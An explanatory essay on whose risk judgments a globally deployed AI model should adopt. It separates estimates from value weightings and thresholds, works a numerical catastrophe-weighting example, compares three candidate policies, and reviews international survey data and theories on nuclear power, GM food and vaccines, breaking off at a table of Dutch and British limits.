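# Whose risk judgments should a globally deployed assistant adopt when cultures disagree?

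## What does an assistant decide when it answers a question about risk?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further on people's judgments of which answers are better and on written guidelines for its behavior. The assistant gives advice in dozens of languages and in nearly every country, often using a single model.

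People ask assistants whether nuclear power is safe, whether to eat food from genetically modified (GM) crops, and whether to vaccinate a child. In surveys, people in different countries answer these questions differently, and national authorities sometimes do too. An assistant with users in all these countries will have a *default stance*, the position it tends to express when the prompt favours no side. Researchers have found such stances on risk in current models. They can arise without anyone choosing them, because the training text, the people who compared the model's answers and the people who wrote its guidelines can each push it one way or the other.

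### The parts of a risk judgment

Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that specialists use the word for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. The last sense entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor accidents in 1975 and is now standard in many technical fields. Someone who asks an assistant whether something is risky usually wants a *risk judgment* instead, which is an overall verdict such as "safe enough". A risk judgment rests on an estimate, a weighting and a threshold, and it usually comes with a recommendation about what to do.

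Suppose a user asks, "Is it safe to live near a nuclear plant?", and the assistant replies, "Yes. The added risk is far smaller than the risk you take by driving, so there is no need to move." Only part of this familiar kind of reply is factual, although all of it reads like a report of facts.

The factual part is the *risk estimate*, a claim about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Evidence can show an estimate to be wrong, but somebody still has to choose what to estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, made such choices when it wrote its safety goals in the 1980s, and the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces them. In 1983 the commission's objective for cancer deaths covered the population within 50 miles of a plant. The final policy of 1986 covered only those within 10 miles,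 because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur there. Averaging over the larger area makes the same plant look safer, since it includes many people who would receive very little radiation. The 1983 goals also left out sabotage, on the ground that nobody had a basis for measuring it. These choices were defensible, but "the added risk" to a person living a mile from a plant could mean any of several numbers, depending on what was chosen.

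Next, the assistant decides the *risk weighting*, which is how much one kind of harm counts against another. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed limits on early deaths from an accident that were five times stricter than its limits on cancer deaths many years later. It also suggested spending up to $5 million to avert an early death and up to $1 million to avert a delayed one. The committee had to judge how much worse it is to die soon than to die later, because no measurement yields that factor of five.

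The invented reply's comparison with driving also contains a weighting, though a less visible one. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip, while neighbours of a plant may not have chosen the risk they face. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of a person who takes a risk to earn a fortune. Most people care whether he endangers himself or somebody else, even if the expected harm is identical. Comparing the plant with driving only by the size of the risk gives that difference zero weight.

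Estimates and weightings are easy to confuse because a person who overestimates the probability of disaster and a person who cares more about avoiding it may both say "too dangerous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism from cautiousness. A pessimist assigns bad outcomes a higher probability than is most plausible. A cautious person may accept the plausible probabilities and still prefer the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcome. Better data can correct the pessimist's estimate, but the cautious person has made no factual error.

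The *acceptable-risk threshold* is the level of risk above which a person or a society wants action taken. The NRC's 1986 policy sets one explicitly. For an average person within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the prompt-death risk that Americans generally face from all other accidents. A second objective limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the fatal-cancer risk from all other causes. The commission thought the ratio low enough that people living nearby would have "no special concern". It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the choice of 0.1% was partly a matter of convenience.

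Two other proposals, both made in 1981 in the same country and industry, set different limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, proposed that a plant should add less than a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk of death for the most exposed neighbour. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound ten times as high, about 1 in 10,000 a year, because people normally accept risks of that size in routine living. He paired it with a far stricter target for designers. According to a table in *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter from TU Delft, an extra yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 shortens life expectancy by about 11 days and one of 1 in 10,000 by about 117 days, a difference of more than three months.

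Some scholars doubt that a threshold of this sort makes sense. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) argues that people never accept a risk in isolation. They accept a course of action after considering its benefits and alternatives, and will take a larger risk for a larger benefit. On this view, a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, and a single permitted level of risk ignores the benefits. Fischhoff's example, which is close to the user's question, compares two people who live by a plant. One is a middle-aged worker who likes the cheap housing and short commute, and the other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A standard that caps the risk at the plant's boundary applies the same limit to both.

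The last part is the *recommended action*, which depends on facts about the place and the person as well as on the other three parts. Whether "there is no need to move" is good advice depends on what moving would cost, whether the district has a working evacuation plan, what local law requires of the operator and residents, and where the user would go. Moving to a cheaper house beside a busy road could easily be worse than staying. An assistant that knows none of this can still make a recommendation, and users will often assume it is part of the science.

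A second invented reply can rest on exactly the same estimates as the earlier one: "A serious accident is unlikely, but it could force thousands of people from their homes. If you have the choice, live further away." The earlier reply compares the plant to driving, while this one emphasizes a possible catastrophe. Neither reply mentions that someone chose how to present the risk.

### A worked example

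Readers most easily miss the weighting, which a simple example can show. Suppose a society must choose between two ways of producing something it needs. Option A causes accidents that kill one person at a time, on average one person a year. Option B normally kills nobody, but each year it has a 0.001 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, so its expected toll is also one death a year (0.001 × 1,000).

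Now suppose the society regards 1,000 deaths at once as worse than 1,000 separate deaths. One simple way to express this is to count an accident with N deaths as N raised to some power α. If α is 1, every death counts the same and the options tie. If α is 1.2, each of A's accidents still counts as 1, so A scores 1 a year. B's accident counts as 1,000 to the power 1.2, or about 3,980, and multiplying by its yearly chance of 0.001 gives B a score of about 4, four times as bad as A. To bring B level with A, engineers would have to cut that chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000.

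The exponent can also fall below 1. A society that cares more about how often accidents happen than about how many people each one kills might use an exponent of 0.84, which would make B the better option by a factor of three.

| Exponent α | Score of A | Score of B | Worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 | about 0.33 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 1.2 | 1 | about 4 | B |

The facts are the same in every row. Two people could agree on every probability and death toll and still rank A and B in opposite orders, and studying accidents further would not resolve their disagreement.

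In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed an exponent of 1.2 for early deaths to give designers an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe, but the two numerical objectives in the final 1986 policy contain no such exponent. The exponent of 0.84 comes from a road safety experiment in which participants chose between policies that traded the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) report it in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of how people make such choices.

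Their review mostly contradicts the common assumption that the public gives extra weight to mass-death accidents. Of the 19 results they tabulate, 13 show the opposite, three are mixed and only three show an aversion to catastrophe. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents worse. Of the three results showing aversion, one failed to replicate and another came from just 22 senior French officials. The third concerned electricity generation, and its participants reacted to the size of a possible nuclear accident but paid little attention to its probability. People may well therefore weigh large accidents differently for roads and for reactors. However, the choices in these studies were hypothetical and most participants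 were American or European, so the results are weak evidence of how people elsewhere weigh disasters.

An exponent of 1 is not neutral, because counting every death equally is also a weighting. Standard cost-benefit analysis uses it, multiplying expected deaths by a fixed sum of money per death and adding no premium for deaths that occur together. Philosophers have attacked this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The fifty-person risk has half the expected deaths, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must prefer it, but critics think it reasonable to refuse. An exponent of 1.2 is just high enough to reverse the ranking, making the fifty-person risk about 9% worse than the other. An assistant that tells a user "A and B are equally dangerous" has therefore chosen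 a weighting, the one in the middle row of the table.

Some regulators openly set how much weight large accidents get. Several European countries use a graph of how often accidents kill at least N people, with a line marking the tolerable limit. According to TU Delft, the regulator chooses the line's starting point, the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, separately from its slope. The starting point acts as a threshold, and the slope sets the weighting. A slope steeper than 1 on the usual logarithmic scales gives large accidents extra weight. Two countries could therefore use the same starting point but different slopes, or the reverse.

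An exponent is still a crude tool. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues for abandoning every formula based only on the number of deaths. An accident is also a signal, and one that kills few people can do immense damage to a society if it leads people to expect more and worse accidents. The example of A and B leaves out this effect, along with evacuated towns and contaminated farmland. An assistant that included them would have to choose more weightings.

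### Three candidate policies

An assistant could follow *local norms*, meaning the laws, official advice, professional practice and prevailing public attitudes of a place. It would tell an American who asked about living near a nuclear plant that the plant is licensed, and might mention the 0.1% objectives. It would tell a user in a country that had shut its reactors on safety grounds that worry about living near one is reasonable and widely shared. For options A and B, it would use whatever exponent the country's regulators or public appear to use. The policy needs a further rule for places where the norms conflict, for instance where the regulator is satisfied and the neighbours are not.

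An assistant could instead follow *expert consensus*, meaning a conclusion that nearly all qualified researchers and assessment bodies share. This consensus is the same in every country, so users everywhere would get the same answer. If a user asked about the nuclear plant, the assistant would give the best estimate of the added risk from routine operation and from accidents, with its uncertainty, regardless of local attitudes. Under a narrow version of this policy, the assistant would give only the estimate, while under a broad version it would also adopt the experts' judgment of whether the risk is acceptable, where they share one. For A and B, the narrow assistant would report one expected death a year each, without ranking one above the other. The broad assistant could rank them only if the experts agreed on an exponent.

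The assistant could also stay *neutral*, which means declining to favour a side on facts, on values or on both. An assistant that was neutral only on values would give the user the estimated risk of living near the plant, explain that some people give great weight to a rare disaster while others count every death alike, and let the user decide. If it were neutral on the facts as well, it would report what the regulator and the plant's opponents say without indicating which of them the evidence supports. For options A and B, an assistant neutral only on values could show the user the whole table without recommending a row.

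## How far do countries disagree about nuclear power, GM food and vaccines?

An assistant that follows local norms gives different answers only where national opinion differs, so the choice between the three policies matters more when publics are further apart. Pollsters have asked about all three technologies in dozens of countries. Eastern Europe is among the wariest regions on GM food and vaccines, and Southern Europe is among the wariest on nuclear power.

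### GM food

The broadest evidence comes from the World Risk Poll, published by the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019). The polling company Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the poll in 2019, mostly face to face. Interviewers asked whether GM foods would "mostly help or mostly harm" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years, and told respondents they could say they had no opinion. Worldwide, 48% expected harm, 21% expected help, and 31% gave neither answer. When asked the same question about nuclear power, more people expected help (40%) than harm (29%).

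The table shows both results for six of the poll's 15 regions.

| Region | GM food: mostly harm | GM food: mostly help | Nuclear: mostly harm | Nuclear: mostly help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 74% | 8% | 38% | 34% |
| Southern Europe | 66% | 17% | 62% | 23% |
| Northern America | 60% | 26% | 37% | 46% |
| Northern/Western Europe | 58% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Eastern Asia | 50% | 17% | 20% | 44% |
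| Eastern Africa | 35% | 43% | 27% | 50% |

Eastern Europeans were the most pessimistic about GM food but split almost evenly on nuclear power. North Americans expected GM food to do harm and nuclear power to help. An assistant therefore could not classify a place as cautious or bold about technology in general.

Views in individual countries can be more extreme than in these regions. In Greece, 84% of people expected harm from GM food, according to *World's greatest worries and risks revealed in first ever global survey*, Lloyd's Register Foundation's press release for the poll. Eastern Africa was the only region where more people expected GM food to help than to harm. In low-income countries, 42% expected it mostly to help, compared with 22% in richer countries.

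In the World Risk Poll, North Americans were about as likely as people in Northern and Western Europe to expect harm from GM food. They differed more in how many expected a benefit. These results fit poorly with the familiar picture of relaxed Americans and fearful Europeans. However, *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of research on how to inform people about risks, cites a meta-analysis that found greater perceived risk from GM products in Europe than in North America or Asia.

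Pew Research Center asked adults in 20 places a narrower question, whether GM foods are safe to eat, and got somewhat different results (*Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods*, 2020). A median of 48% said the foods were unsafe, 13% said they were safe, and 37% chose the option of saying they did not know enough. Russians were among the most suspicious, with 70% saying unsafe. Australians were evenly split, with 31% saying safe and 31% unsafe. In the World Risk Poll, by contrast, 49% of people in Australia and New Zealand expected GM food mostly to do harm. The two populations are not identical, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap, since a person can think a food is safe to eat and still expect it to hurt farmers.

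European concern about GM food looks even smaller when people pick their worries from a list. In a 2019 survey for the European Union, only 27% chose GM ingredients, fewer than chose pesticide residues or antibiotics, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website favourable to biotechnology.

*Japanese Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food* (Komoto, Okamoto and colleagues, 2016) compares Japan, France, the United States and the United Kingdom, using a 2013 online survey of 1,705 people aged 30 and over. Participants rated their resistance to ten GM products, including fast-growing salmon, pest-resistant crops and blue roses. Resistance was highest among the French, followed by the Japanese, and lower among the Americans and the British. Japanese participants who were willing to buy GM food wanted a discount of about 30%, compared with about 20% in the other countries.

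The researchers chose these countries for the positions their governments took at an international food-standards meeting in 2001. The United States favoured GM foods, France opposed them, and Britain and Japan were neutral. Twelve years later, the British and Japanese publics clearly differed, so a government's position can be a poor guide to what its citizens think. The samples are a weakness, because about 25% of the invited Japanese panel members agreed to take part but under 3% of the Americans did, and people who volunteer for a survey may not resemble those who ignore it.

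More recent studies of GM food tend to cover one country each. *Public perception of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Montenegro* found that 76.9% of respondents thought GMOs endanger human health. *Scientific, social, ecological rationality and public attitudes toward genetically modified food* reported an average attitude of 3.30 in three Chinese cities, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. These two studies cannot show a trend, but they do not suggest that the hostility of 2019 has disappeared.

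### Nuclear power

The main recent survey on nuclear power is the Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy index (PACE). Radiant Energy Group, an energy consultancy, commissions and analyses the survey, and the market research firm Savanta collects the data. Radiant also encourages investors to include nuclear power, which is a reason to treat the results with care, but readers can judge the survey questions, which Radiant publishes.

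Savanta surveyed 31,831 adults online in 31 countries between November 2024 and May 2025. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds global public support for nuclear remains high* reports that 46% supported nuclear energy and 23% opposed it, and that supporters outnumbered opponents in 22 of the countries. The previous wave of the survey found the same level of support but 28% opposition. The drop in opposition may not mean that people changed their minds, because the earlier wave covered only 20 countries.

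Radiant Energy Group's *Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy* (2023) gives the national figures for that earlier wave, in which 20,122 people said whether they supported or opposed using nuclear energy to generate electricity in their country. Opponents outnumbered supporters in three countries, Spain (47% to 31%), Brazil (40% to 27%) and Japan (40% to 29%). China's public was the most favourable, with 61% in support and 15% opposed, and Russia's was almost identical. Radiant warns that Chinese respondents are less inclined to answer "don't know", which can make their support look firmer than support in other countries.

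Germans favoured nuclear power by 42% to 29%, although their country has phased out its reactors. In 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 52% of Germans had backed their government's decision to close every reactor, according to GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011), a poll of 23 countries for the BBC World Service. The two polls' questions differ too much to measure the change, but the results suggest that an assistant trained on old text could give a user in Berlin an outdated account of what Germans think. GlobeScan also found that opposition to new reactors had grown significantly in most of the countries it had tracked since 2005, but that the accident had little effect in Britain or the United States.

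Measured support for nuclear power can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the country. In 2024, Savanta surveyed nearly 24,000 people in 23 American states and found that 40% supported nuclear energy and 27% opposed it. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) lists this as the lowest support among several recent polls. Gallup found 61% of Americans in favour, according to World Nuclear News' *Surveys show US public support for nuclear energy*. Bisconti Research, which has polled Americans about nuclear energy since 1983, found about 75% in favour in 2024.

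These American results span 35 percentage points, more than the 30 points between Spain and China in PACE. They differ partly because the polls allow different answers. *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, an overview of polling by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, prints the questions. Gallup and Bisconti offer two answers in favour and two against, so a person with no firm view has to lean one way or refuse. PACE also offers "neither support nor oppose". But Gallup and Bisconti use almost the same wording and still differ by about 14 points, so wording cannot explain the whole spread.

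### Vaccines

Most people in most countries think vaccines are safe, which sets vaccines apart from nuclear power and GM food. In 2018 the health charity Wellcome ran its Global Monitor, a worldwide survey of attitudes to science and health. Globally, 79% of people agreed at least somewhat that vaccines are safe and 7% disagreed, according to *Wellcome Global Monitor* by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group that studies public trust in vaccines.

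Regional differences were still large. The Scientist's *Study Finds Low Trust in Vaccines in Europe* reports that nearly everyone in Bangladesh and Rwanda agreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 72% of North Americans and 50% of Eastern Europeans. Even in France, which had the lowest confidence in the world, only a third of people disagreed that vaccines are safe. France had also come last in a 2015 survey of 67 countries, in which 41% of French respondents disagreed, against a global average of 12%. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *The State of Vaccine Confidence* (2016) describes that survey, which also found high levels of doubt in Bosnia and Herzegovina (36%) and Russia (28%).

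Vaccine confidence has changed considerably since then. De Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, modelled trends across 149 countries from 2015 to 2019 and estimated that people in South Korea, the Philippines, Indonesia, Pakistan and Afghanistan became less convinced that vaccines are safe, effective and important. But *Global vaccine confidence trends among adults above and below age 65* reports that confidence rose in most regions until 2019 and fell between 2019 and 2022.

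The newest large survey, the Global Listening Project, covered 70,781 people in 70 countries. Confidence in vaccine safety had declined in 90% of the countries, most steeply in Hungary and Romania (Finnegan 2025, *How COVID reshaped attitudes to vaccination*). Only 64% of Europeans agreed that vaccines are safe, the lowest share of any region (Karafillakis 2026, *Vaccine confidence trends in 2026*). Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia are among the most sceptical countries, and confidence in safety has fallen by more than 20 points since 2015 in Germany, Sweden, Morocco, Tunisia and South Korea (Yeyati Preiss, *Vaccine Skepticism Has Risen in the U.S*).

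Some of the populations most confident in vaccines are in poorer countries. *Vaccine confidence and potential implications for new tuberculosis vaccines* gives combined confidence scores for 2023 of 98.5% in Vietnam, 95.5% in Ethiopia and 91.8% in India. The study covers only 18 countries, all with serious tuberculosis problems, and leaves out people who answered "don't know", which raises the scores.

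Some published figures are hard to believe. *Did the pandemic increase vaccine confidence?* (Joi, 2025) reports that only 17.45% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa said they trusted vaccines in 2022. Two years later, the Global Listening Project found that confidence in vaccine safety was lowest in Europe, at 64%. The 17% figure may rest on a much stricter definition of trust. An assistant that took it at face value would tell users in Cairo or Amman that their neighbours overwhelmingly distrust vaccines.

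### Disagreement inside countries

A national or regional percentage also doesn't show how much people in one place disagree with each other. Eastern Europe and Eastern Africa are the furthest apart of the World Risk Poll's regions on GM food, with 74% and 35% answering "mostly harm". Two people chosen at random, one from each region, would disagree on that answer 57% of the time. Two people from Eastern Africa would disagree 46% of the time, and two from Eastern Europe 38%, so the difference between the regions adds less disagreement than the averages suggest.

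If the two regions are weighted equally, the region a person lives in accounts for about 15% of the variation in this answer. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that, across all countries in the poll, the country people live in accounts for only 14% of the variation in how they rate their government's safety performance.

Countries often have no majority view on nuclear power. In 13 of the 20 countries in the 2023 PACE survey, neither supporters nor opponents reached 50%. Opposition was highest in Spain, at 47%. By contrast, Greek views on GM food and Vietnamese views on vaccines are close enough to unanimous that an assistant could reasonably call them national views.

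Opinion on nuclear power divides about as sharply by gender as by geography. In high-income countries, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 47% of men expected nuclear power to mostly help, while 39% expected it to mostly harm. Among women, the figures were 30% and 47%. In a 2024 poll of Australians cited by the World Nuclear Association, 51% of men and 26% of women thought nuclear energy would be good for the country. An assistant that gave all Australians the average Australian view would match the views of few men or women.

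Views on GM food also differ by gender within countries. South Korean women were 20 percentage points more likely than South Korean men to call it unsafe, and American women were 16 points more likely than American men, according to Pew Research Center. Views also differ by science education. Among Dutch people with some education beyond secondary school, half of those who had taken at least three science courses thought GM food was safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer.

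In the United States, confidence in vaccines divides along political lines. Yeyati Preiss cites a Pew study in which 80% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans expressed high confidence in childhood vaccines. This 32-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between North America and Eastern Europe in the 2018 Wellcome survey, although the two surveys asked different questions. Age has come to matter more in the European Union, where adults under 35 lost confidence faster than older people between 2018 and 2022, as Karafillakis shows.

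The result can also depend on which people within a country are counted. In 2022, 88% of Americans living near nuclear plants held positive opinions of nuclear energy, compared with 77% of the general public, according to Bisconti's polling. If a user asks about living near a plant, the neighbours' opinions seem at least as relevant as the general public's.

### What the answers leave out

Spaniards who tell a pollster that nuclear power will mostly harm the country may have different reasons, but the pollster records the same answer. Some may think the risk is high, some may give rare disasters extra weight, and others may distrust the officials who inspect Spain's plants. People who distrust the officials might accept the technology in other hands, and better evidence on accident rates will persuade them only if it comes from a source they trust.

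Some of the hostility to GM food may reflect a general distrust of the food supply. In high-income countries, 74% of people who were "very worried" about being harmed by the food they eat thought GM food would mostly do harm, compared with 45% of those who were not worried at all.

Many supporters of nuclear energy evidently see a risk and accept it. In PACE's 2023 wave, 79% of respondents mentioned a concern about nuclear safety, and more of that group supported nuclear energy (40%) than opposed it (33%). Opposition did not always mean wanting to close reactors. Of the people who said they "tend to oppose" nuclear energy, 54% wanted existing plants to keep operating and 17% wanted new ones.

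People asked about "vaccines" may also have different vaccines in mind. For *A global survey to understand general vaccine trust*, D'Silva, Fullerton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of seven countries in August 2023, asking specifically about COVID-19 vaccines. Trust ranged from 84.6% in Brazil to 55.0% in France. Someone who distrusts those vaccines may still have no doubts about the measles vaccine, and a parent asking an assistant about a baby's first injections needs an answer about those injections. Attitudes also don't reliably predict what people do. Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia keep vaccination rates above 90% through mandates, despite public scepticism.

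None of the survey questions on these technologies separates how large people think the risks are from how much those risks matter to them and how much risk they would accept. Until pollsters ask about each, nobody can tell whether Greeks and East Africans disagree about the facts of GM food or about how much those facts matter.

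## Why do countries disagree about the same risk?

An assistant needs to know why people in different countries disagree about a risk, because a user who has the facts wrong needs a different reply from one who has them right but cares about something else. Psychologists, anthropologists and economists have proposed different explanations, each of which fits some disagreements better than others.

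### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues developed the *psychometric paradigm* in the United States in the 1970s. It explains perceived risk by features of the hazard, chiefly dread and unfamiliarity. Researchers ask people to rate a list of hazards on scales such as how voluntary the risk is, how far people can control it and how many it could kill at once, then average the ratings for each hazard.

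Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For example, people tend to see the hazards they dread as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, can therefore replace the many ratings with two scores and lose little information. The first score, dread, combines the ratings just mentioned. The second, unfamiliarity, combines ratings of how new the hazard is, how well science understands it, and whether its effects are delayed or hard to see.

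In an early study of 30 hazards, nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Participants rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreaded, so radiation alone cannot account for the fear of reactors. The researchers could almost perfectly predict the average risk judgments of students and of members of an American civic group from ratings of dread and deadliness and the participants' own guesses at the death toll.

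These predictions concern averages, and they usually become less accurate when researchers try to predict each person's judgment. They also explain why one population fears reactors more than X-rays, not why Spaniards oppose nuclear power and the Chinese support it. They could explain that difference only if reactors seemed more dreadful or less familiar to Spaniards than to the Chinese.

Familiarity alone does not explain why some countries fear a risk more than others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for the New Behavioral Model in Energy Transition Age*, note that nuclear risks are well known in Japan and comparatively unknown in the United States. Yet opponents outnumber supporters in Japan, while the reverse is true in the United States, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear came only from unfamiliarity. The Japanese know nuclear risk partly through accidents,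 which are unlikely to reassure them.

Slovic's overview, *Perception of risk* (1987), presents this research as a way for officials to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard. An assistant can use it the same way. A user who calls nuclear power "riskier" than driving may be ranking the two by dread, in which case a table of death rates would not address her concern. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Dan Kahan disagree about whether policymakers should give such fears any weight.

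### Worldviews

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people fear what threatens their preferred way of organising society, an idea known as the *cultural theory of risk*. Douglas thought psychologists had taken the politics out of risk by treating fears as products of the individual mind.

The theory sorts outlooks along two dimensions. "Group" is how much control the collective has over its members, and "grid" is how firmly rank and role divide them. Egalitarians, who favour strong groups without ranks, readily believe that industry endangers the environment because that belief supports restricting commerce, which they see as a source of inequality. Individualists, who want weak groups and weak ranks, doubt the danger because accepting it would justify interference with markets. Hierarchists doubt it because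 it reflects badly on the people in charge. Fatalists live under firm ranks without belonging to a strong group.

Kahan and his colleagues turned this into a psychological claim, *cultural cognition*, that people's values affect how they take in evidence. In experiments on nanotechnology, they gave the same information to people with different values. Those inclined to doubt environmental risks concluded that the benefits would outweigh the risks, while those inclined to believe in such risks concluded the opposite. In another experiment, people were more likely to accept a scientist with elite credentials as an expert when the scientist's position suited their own values. An assistant that cites "the experts" may therefore persuade only users who already agree with them.

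The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that worldviews explain only a small fraction of the differences in how people perceive risk. A correlation of 0.3 between a worldview score and perceived risk, for example, would account for only 9% of the variation. This is a good reason not to guess a person's fears from her politics, but a weaker reason to ignore worldviews when comparing countries, because the results on GM food showed that where a person lives doesn't explain much of the variation either. A more serious problem for global comparisons is that researchers built and tested many of the worldview scales on American political disputes. Douglas herself criticised cultural cognition's conception of values as too closely modelled on those disputes.

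Worldviews and dread may be parts of the same process. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024) tested this with an online survey of 629 French people about hazards including nuclear power and GM organisms. Participants' values were associated with how they saw a hazard's features, such as whether it was common or dreadful, beneficial or costly, and whether it affected few people or many. Those perceptions were in turn associated with how risky they thought the hazard was. The pattern varied considerably between hazards.

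Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,027 Koreans and Japanese and found that people who saw nuclear power as risky were more likely to act against it, for instance by signing petitions. The data also fitted the reverse explanation, that acting against nuclear power led people to see it as riskier. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first.

### National culture

*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, published in *Management Science*, compares countries using the World Risk Poll. The poll asked people how likely they thought various everyday harms were and whether they had experienced them. People in more individualistic countries perceived lower risk, even after the researchers controlled for personal experience. Without that control, the difference might only have reflected more harm in less individualistic countries.

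Immigrants offer a further check because people of different origins who live in one country share its roads, hospitals and regulators. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern among first- and second-generation immigrants. The pattern was also weaker when they replaced individualism with a measure of how tightly extended families were bound together in the past. A culture's influence may fade after migration, or part of the original pattern may come from something else that individualistic countries have in common.

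The finding concerns everyday risks and does not hold for every technology. Northern America and Northern and Western Europe are among the most individualistic parts of the world, yet people there are much more likely than East Africans to expect harm from GM food. If an assistant assumed that a Kenyan user worries more about GM food than a Canadian because Kenya is less individualistic, it would probably be wrong.

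### Trust, accidents and scandals

Few people can inspect a reactor or test a vaccine, so most rely on those who can. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* reports that trust is central to how people respond to nearly every hazard studied, and that it matters most when people know little about the technology.

Public opinion can change quickly after an accident. For three decades, between 20% and 30% of Japanese people viewed nuclear power negatively. Within six months of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the figure was 70%, according to survey research that Kim and colleagues cite. Officials had also damaged public trust by concealing problems and giving out false information about safety at the plant. In South Korea, positive attitudes to nuclear safety fell from 60% in 2009 to 34% in 2012. The Korean government then reported that suppliers had fitted reactors with improperly certified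 parts.

Trust in government influenced people's views of nuclear power more in Japan than in Korea, while trust in the media mattered more in Korea. Quoting a regulator could therefore affect users in Tokyo and Seoul differently.

Food scandals may have had a similar influence on European views of GM food. In 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. GM soya began arriving in Europe the same year. But the scandal cannot be the whole explanation, because it was centred on Britain, and the British resisted GM food less than the French did in the 2013 four-country survey.

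*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern and serious harm to society. In its framework, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of an event, choosing what to emphasise and adding their own interpretation. People then react, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and these reactions cause further harm. The same process can make a serious hazard seem smaller than it is. The framework is better at describing how a reaction spread than at predicting which event will cause one.

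Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), acknowledges that the historical risk of death in such activities was low. After a public consultation, the British government still introduced a type of licensing system that it normally reserves for work such as making explosives or running nuclear installations. HSE says this is because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such trips. That expectation is a value, so the low death rate does not refute it.

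Other reactions rest on a false estimate of the risk. Kim and colleagues cite research that attributed about 2,500 additional abortions in Greece to an unfounded fear of radiation from the Chernobyl accident. Accurate advice from a source the women trusted could have prevented many of them.

### Different circumstances

Two countries can agree on every estimate and hold the same values and still reach different verdicts, because they face different choices. Nuclear power is more attractive to a country that would otherwise import coal than to one with plenty of hydroelectric power. A yellow fever vaccine is well worth its small risk where the virus circulates, and usually pointless for someone who will never go there. People in low-income countries may be more hopeful about GM food partly because more of them farm.

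Dutch engineers have developed a formula for acceptable risk, set out by TU Delft, that limits a person's yearly risk of death to β × 1 in 10,000, where β depends on how voluntary the activity is and how much the person gains from it. β is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving and 0.01 for living near a factory, so the permitted risk ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The engineers took these values from accident statistics, assuming that people accept the risks they run, which is doubtful for anyone who had no alternative.

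### Official limits differ too

Governments also set different limits for the same kind of accident. For industrial sites, the Dutch and the British have both drawn limit lines on the graph of accident frequency and deaths described earlier. TU Delft gives the formula for such a line as C/N^α, where N is the number of deaths, C sets the line's height and α sets its slope. In the Dutch version, C is 0.001 and α is 2, so the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* lists Dutch limits for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths that match this formula.

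The British criterion is a single point. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical plants, extended this to other numbers of deaths by assuming that α is 1, which makes the constant C equal to 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

| Deaths in one accident (at least) | Dutch limit per year: 0.001/N² | British limit per year: 0.01/N | British limit ÷ Dutch limit |
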